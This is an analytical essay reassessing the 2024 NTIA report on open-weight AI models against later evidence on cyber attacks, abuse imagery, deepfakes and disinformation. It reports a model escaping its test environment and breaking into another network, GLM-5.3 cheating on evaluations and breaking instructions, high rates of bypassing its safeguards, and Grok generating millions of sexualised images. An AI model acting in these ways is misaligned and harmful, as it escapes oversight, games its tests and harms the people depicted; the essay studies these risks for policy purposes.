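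The NTIA report's one real example of a cyber attack is weak evidence. The main text says Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, while an endnote says it "has already helped" attackers design tools for this. Both claims rely on one news article about findings from the security company CrowdStrike. Even if the endnote is right, it shows only that criminals used an open model, and they might have done just as well with a closed model or no model at all.

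### Cyber attacks in 2026

Open models used to be poor at complex attacks. In a 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles and then tested it in simulated networks. Both gpt-oss and o3 failed every time unless they had hints.

A year later, GLM-5.3 did far better. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that the model, which Z.AI released in August 2026, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. The researchers, from Epoch AI, spent about $1,000 on computing. This was a controlled test, but it undermines the NCSC's assumption that such work would continue to need human experts. The NCSC's forecast covered only the near term, so it may have been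 right when NTIA cited it.

Other tests gave broadly similar results. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages. The model also broke instructions in separate evaluations, which is a reason to treat its test scores with some caution.

Closed models are still ahead of open ones in cyber ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, a level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This gap is longer than the two or three months Raschka measured for general ability.

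Open weights can add risk even while closed models are stronger, because what an attacker can do depends on how much of a model's ability they can use. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues have an interest in that comparison, since they work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI. But if the comparison is roughly right, a weaker open model can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one, and GLM-5.3 would meet NTIA's first condition.

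It probably met the third condition too when it came out. In September 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It is now part of the baseline for later models.

It is less clear how much harm has followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that open models would accelerate existing risks without causing a sudden change. This is close to NTIA's view. Then, in October 2026, a wave of serious software flaws was disclosed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being "nervous" about it. Lambert pointed out that an attacker with a working browser exploit must still get victims to visit a malicious website. It is also unclear from the disclosures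 how much open models contributed, since defenders look for flaws too.

### Defensive uses

NTIA weighed these risks against the benefits to defenders. A company can keep sensitive data private by using an open model, and can cheaply adapt the model to a narrow job, as researchers did with Security-BERT, a small model for detecting threats. Defenders can also use a model's offensive capabilities to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, or to imitate the attackers they expect to face. NTIA added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, which limits how much of this benefit depends on open weights.

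The evidence that models help defenders is now stronger. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). But closed models can also find flaws. Selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues reported. Under NTIA's test, open weights are credited only with benefits beyond those of closed models. Here, those are mainly privacy, lower cost and access for defenders whom no company has selected.

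Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. The Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime, so defenders may need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

### Evasion of human control

Executive Order 14110 named a third danger, that a model might evade human control through deception. NTIA discussed it mainly in endnote 7, where it called the risk "as-yet speculative" and said it could not yet cover the subject in meaningful depth. It argued that such harm would probably require more capable systems with wider permissions than those of 2024. AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. One of NTIA's sources observed that agents had done well in the video game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real use.

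The premise that AI models are too weak to cause harm outside human control is out of date. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI model discovered new software flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The consultancy has reason to stress the threat because it sells cybersecurity services, but a model that can do this can cause such harm.

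The endnote's argument about open weights holds up better. People who download a model can remove its safeguards and give it permissions its developer never intended, and both matter more when the model can act competently on its own. NTIA did not estimate how much risk this adds, and the July incident doesn't show how much either.

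## Sexual abuse imagery, political deepfakes and disinformation

NTIA was more confident in its findings about sexual images than about any other hazard. It found that people were already using open models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without consent. It concluded that open models had added to the risk from closed models and existing technology, because they let people make so many images so quickly.

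### The case against open image models

Open models made realistic fake images quicker and easier to make. These used to take hours of work and considerable skill with photo-editing software, and most synthetic CSAM was unrealistic, in the style of anime for instance. The provider of a closed model can block requests, but nobody limits how much a person can generate with an open model on their own computer. NTIA therefore expected offenders to produce enough to overwhelm platforms' moderators and the police.

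NTIA drew its evidence mainly from child-protection groups and researchers. Thorn, a non-profit, told the agency that offenders were sexualising innocent photographs of children to extort them, and that children were using AI-made images to bully each other. The Stanford Internet Observatory had documented a sharp rise in AI-made child sexual abuse material in 2023, and had found real abuse images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open image generator. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse imagery and has it taken down, had reported AI images that people could easily mistake for photographs.

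This is better evidence of harm than NTIA had for weapons or hacking, because it involves actual victims. The evidence for the comparison with closed models is weaker, since NTIA cited only one source, the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, and noted in the same endnote that the paper's argument was "specifically for NCII". NTIA itself extended the conclusion to CSAM.

It also wrote that the legal system was not equipped for the influx, citing a 2019 *New York Times* article about the 45 million photos and videos that technology companies had reported in 2018. The article shows that investigators were overloaded before AI image generators were in wide use, but it does not show how much work AI has added since.

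### Models too small to count

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's threshold of 10 billion. The largest version, Stable Diffusion XL, has about 3 billion. NTIA knew of no open image generator above the threshold, and said that it had extrapolated its whole discussion of social risks from smaller models.

NTIA's finding has a problem with the second of its three conditions, which compares dual-use foundation models with everything outside that definition. The finding easily passes the comparison with older technology such as photo editors. But the definition also excludes small AI models, which caused the harm that NTIA documented. If nobody had yet released a large open image generator, such models had not added to that harm.

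So the finding is well supported for open image models in general, but it fails NTIA's own test for the class of models the agency was asked about. It could still be right as a forecast, since NTIA expected the threat to grow as models improved. Two days after the report came out, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters and downloadable weights. But the second condition would still require evidence that models of that size help offenders do things they can't already do with smaller ones.

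NTIA acknowledged in its policy chapter that restrictions may miss important risks if they are not carefully scoped. For example, people make child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery with open models "well below" the threshold. A ban on new dual-use open models would therefore have had the least effect on the hazard for which NTIA had the most evidence. Lowering the threshold would not fix this either, because people already have Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their computers.

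### Closed models and Grok

NTIA's comparison relies on closed providers being able to prevent abusive images more easily. But NTIA acknowledged that its best-known example, the sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024, came from a closed model.

A much larger case followed two years later. Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI hosts and has built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

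The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and put the total at just over 3 million, including more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It extrapolated the second figure from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Some writers have since misdescribed what this estimate counts. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. But the campaign group counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and not every such image of a child meets the legal definition of CSAM.

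Even so, the episode shows that a closed model can produce abusive images on an enormous scale if its operator allows it. According to Vergnolle, internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. X had published three annual reports on its platform's risks, none of which assessed Grok.

X's later restrictions fit NTIA's argument better. On 8 January X limited image generation on Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later it barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok mostly stopped producing bikini pictures there, though Conger and colleagues found that its separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The developer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could not have imposed even these partial limits, because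 the model's weights were public.

Closed providers can intervene in ways that open developers can't, but they might not do so. A careless closed provider also raises the baseline risk against which open models are compared, which makes open models appear to add less risk.

### What the figures count

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publish the main figures. In the US, technology companies and the public report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, which describes the AI-related reports in *Generative AI (GAI)*. The British figures for 2025 come from the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, and those for early 2026 come from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

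| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | 1.5 million in 2025, against 67,000 in 2024 | Reports with any link to generative AI |
| NCMEC | 158,000 from 2023 to 2025 | Reported images and videos that staff judged to be AI-generated |
| IWF | 4,586 in 2025 | Realistic AI-generated still images that are criminal in the UK |
| IWF | 3,440 in 2025, against 13 in 2024 | Photo-realistic AI-generated videos |
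| Pandey | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | AI-generated still images that the IWF found |

None of these figures separates open models from closed ones, so they can show that the problem is growing but not whether open weights are the cause.

The largest number is the least informative, because the US reporting form had one box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for several different reasons. In the first half of 2025 they filed 485,000 reports with the box ticked, and newspapers described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been scanning its planned training data for known images of real victims.

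Amazon reviewed its nearly 1.1 million reports for 2025 of suspected abuse imagery in training data and found that 99.6% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the rest.

Of the other reports, more than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and over 30,000 concerned users who had tried to generate it by uploading a file and typing instructions. About 145,000 more concerned users who had applied AI to an existing abuse file without written instructions. Companies can report only the activity they can see, which is usually on their own servers. They can't report someone who runs an open model at home unless that person shares the results, so these figures probably understate the role of open models.

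The IWF's analysts assess each image, which makes its numbers more reliable but much smaller. About 1% of the abuse images they recorded in 2025 were AI-generated. By Pandey's figures, the 6,310 AI images from the first half of 2026 are 40% more than in all of 2025, but 2025 seems to have been a low year for still images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counted 8,029 images and videos together for 2025, up 14%. That implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all still images, so the number of still images must have dropped by about a third in 2025 as the number of videos rose sharply. At its first-half rate, 2026 would still easily exceed both years.

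Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the suspected fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

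### Laws that leave most weights alone

Governments have mostly responded by regulating images and tools. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. (NCMEC runs a separate removal service with the same name.)

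The Act works the same way whether the image came from Grok, Stable Diffusion or a photo editor, so Congress did not have to settle how much of the harm comes from open weights. Its weakness is that the victim usually has to find the image first, and by then others may have saved it.

Britain has gone further by making it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate abuse material, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The law restricts weights according to a model's purpose, so it can cover the small models that NTIA's threshold misses. It is less useful against general-purpose image generators that offenders misuse. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026, although Vergnolle doubted that Europe needed new rules as much as it needed to enforce existing ones. The European Commission had still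 not decided its case over Grok.

### Political deepfakes

NTIA was much less sure about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. It first said that malicious actors' ability to make political deepfakes with open models "has introduced marginal risk" to democratic processes. A page later it wrote that current dual-use open models "may not substantially exacerbate" the problem, because people could already make deepfakes with closed models. The first statement alone would mislead a reader about NTIA's conclusion, but the two are compatible if the added risk is small or comes from models below the size threshold. Most open models that could make deepfakes were below it.

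It gave three main examples:

- In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. Somebody had cloned the voice with a closed model.
- During India's 2024 election, campaigners for Prime Minister Modi and other politicians used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. Some observers feared that voters would take the videos for real. At least some accounts after the election said this had not happened, and that the technology had helped politicians speak to voters in India's 22 official languages.
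- In 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. NTIA did not say what kind of model its makers had used.

Only one example, therefore, clearly involves open models, and in that case politicians' own supporters made the videos and the feared harm may never have happened. Although the examples show that political deepfakes exist, they are not evidence that open weights have made them worse, so NTIA's more cautious second statement is better supported.

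Open weights plausibly matter less for political deepfakes than for sexual images. A sexual image can harm the person in it even if only a few classmates see it, so every extra image matters. A political deepfake has to reach and fool many voters, and one good forgery from a closed model can do that as well as a thousand from an open one. As people learn that recordings can be faked, they may also stop believing real ones, a wider danger that NTIA called the "liar's dividend", but closed models contribute to that too.

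Meta's experience supports the cautious view. In December 2024, the company reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. The figure excludes undetected fakes, and Meta has an interest in playing down the danger because it runs social networks and releases open models.

### Making propaganda and spreading it

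Disinformation is false content spread to deceive. NTIA distinguished it from misinformation, which also includes honest mistakes and chatbots' own errors. The agency described assessments of the added risk from open models as "mixed" and set out a dispute about what limits a propaganda campaign.

Some researchers expected AI to make propaganda better and cheaper, and to lead more political actors to try it. Goldstein and colleagues made this case in 2023 and also predicted new methods, such as propaganda tailored to its reader. Open models strengthen the argument because nobody can cut off a propagandist's access by closing an account. A foreign government could also use open models to write more fluently in its targets' language.

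Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, had argued that the cost of writing propaganda was never the bottleneck. Suppose a campaign controls accounts that reach 50,000 people. If it uses a model to write 1,000 articles a day instead of 10, it has more to show those people but reaches no one new. On this view, extra volume matters only if it overwhelms the platforms' moderators, and Kapoor and colleagues doubted that it would. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment added that disinformation is far older than AI, and that the same tools may help people who fight it.

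NTIA did not choose between them, which was reasonable given the evidence it had. It did overstate one point, writing that there was evidence of people "already" using open models to create disinformation. The endnote quotes a comment in which the campaign group Access Now says only that bad actors can get hold of the models and "potentially misuse them".

Better evidence has appeared since. The security company Recorded Future reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that a Russian network of fake news sites was writing its articles with its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. The network chose open weights over a Western provider's service, which could have detected it and cut it off. This supports NTIA's concern about control, but does not show how many people the articles persuaded.

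The 2024 dispute also mostly concerned articles and posts, while chatbots can argue with people one at a time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. Extra training in persuasion made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about as persuasive as OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

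This weakens the idea that open models only make propaganda cheaper, since people who have the weights can also make it more convincing. The model has 8 billion parameters, so like the image generators it falls below NTIA's size threshold. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a propagandist still has to find people willing to do so. AI might help with that too, for example by running fake accounts that chat like real people. Cheaper production would then also mean wider distribution.
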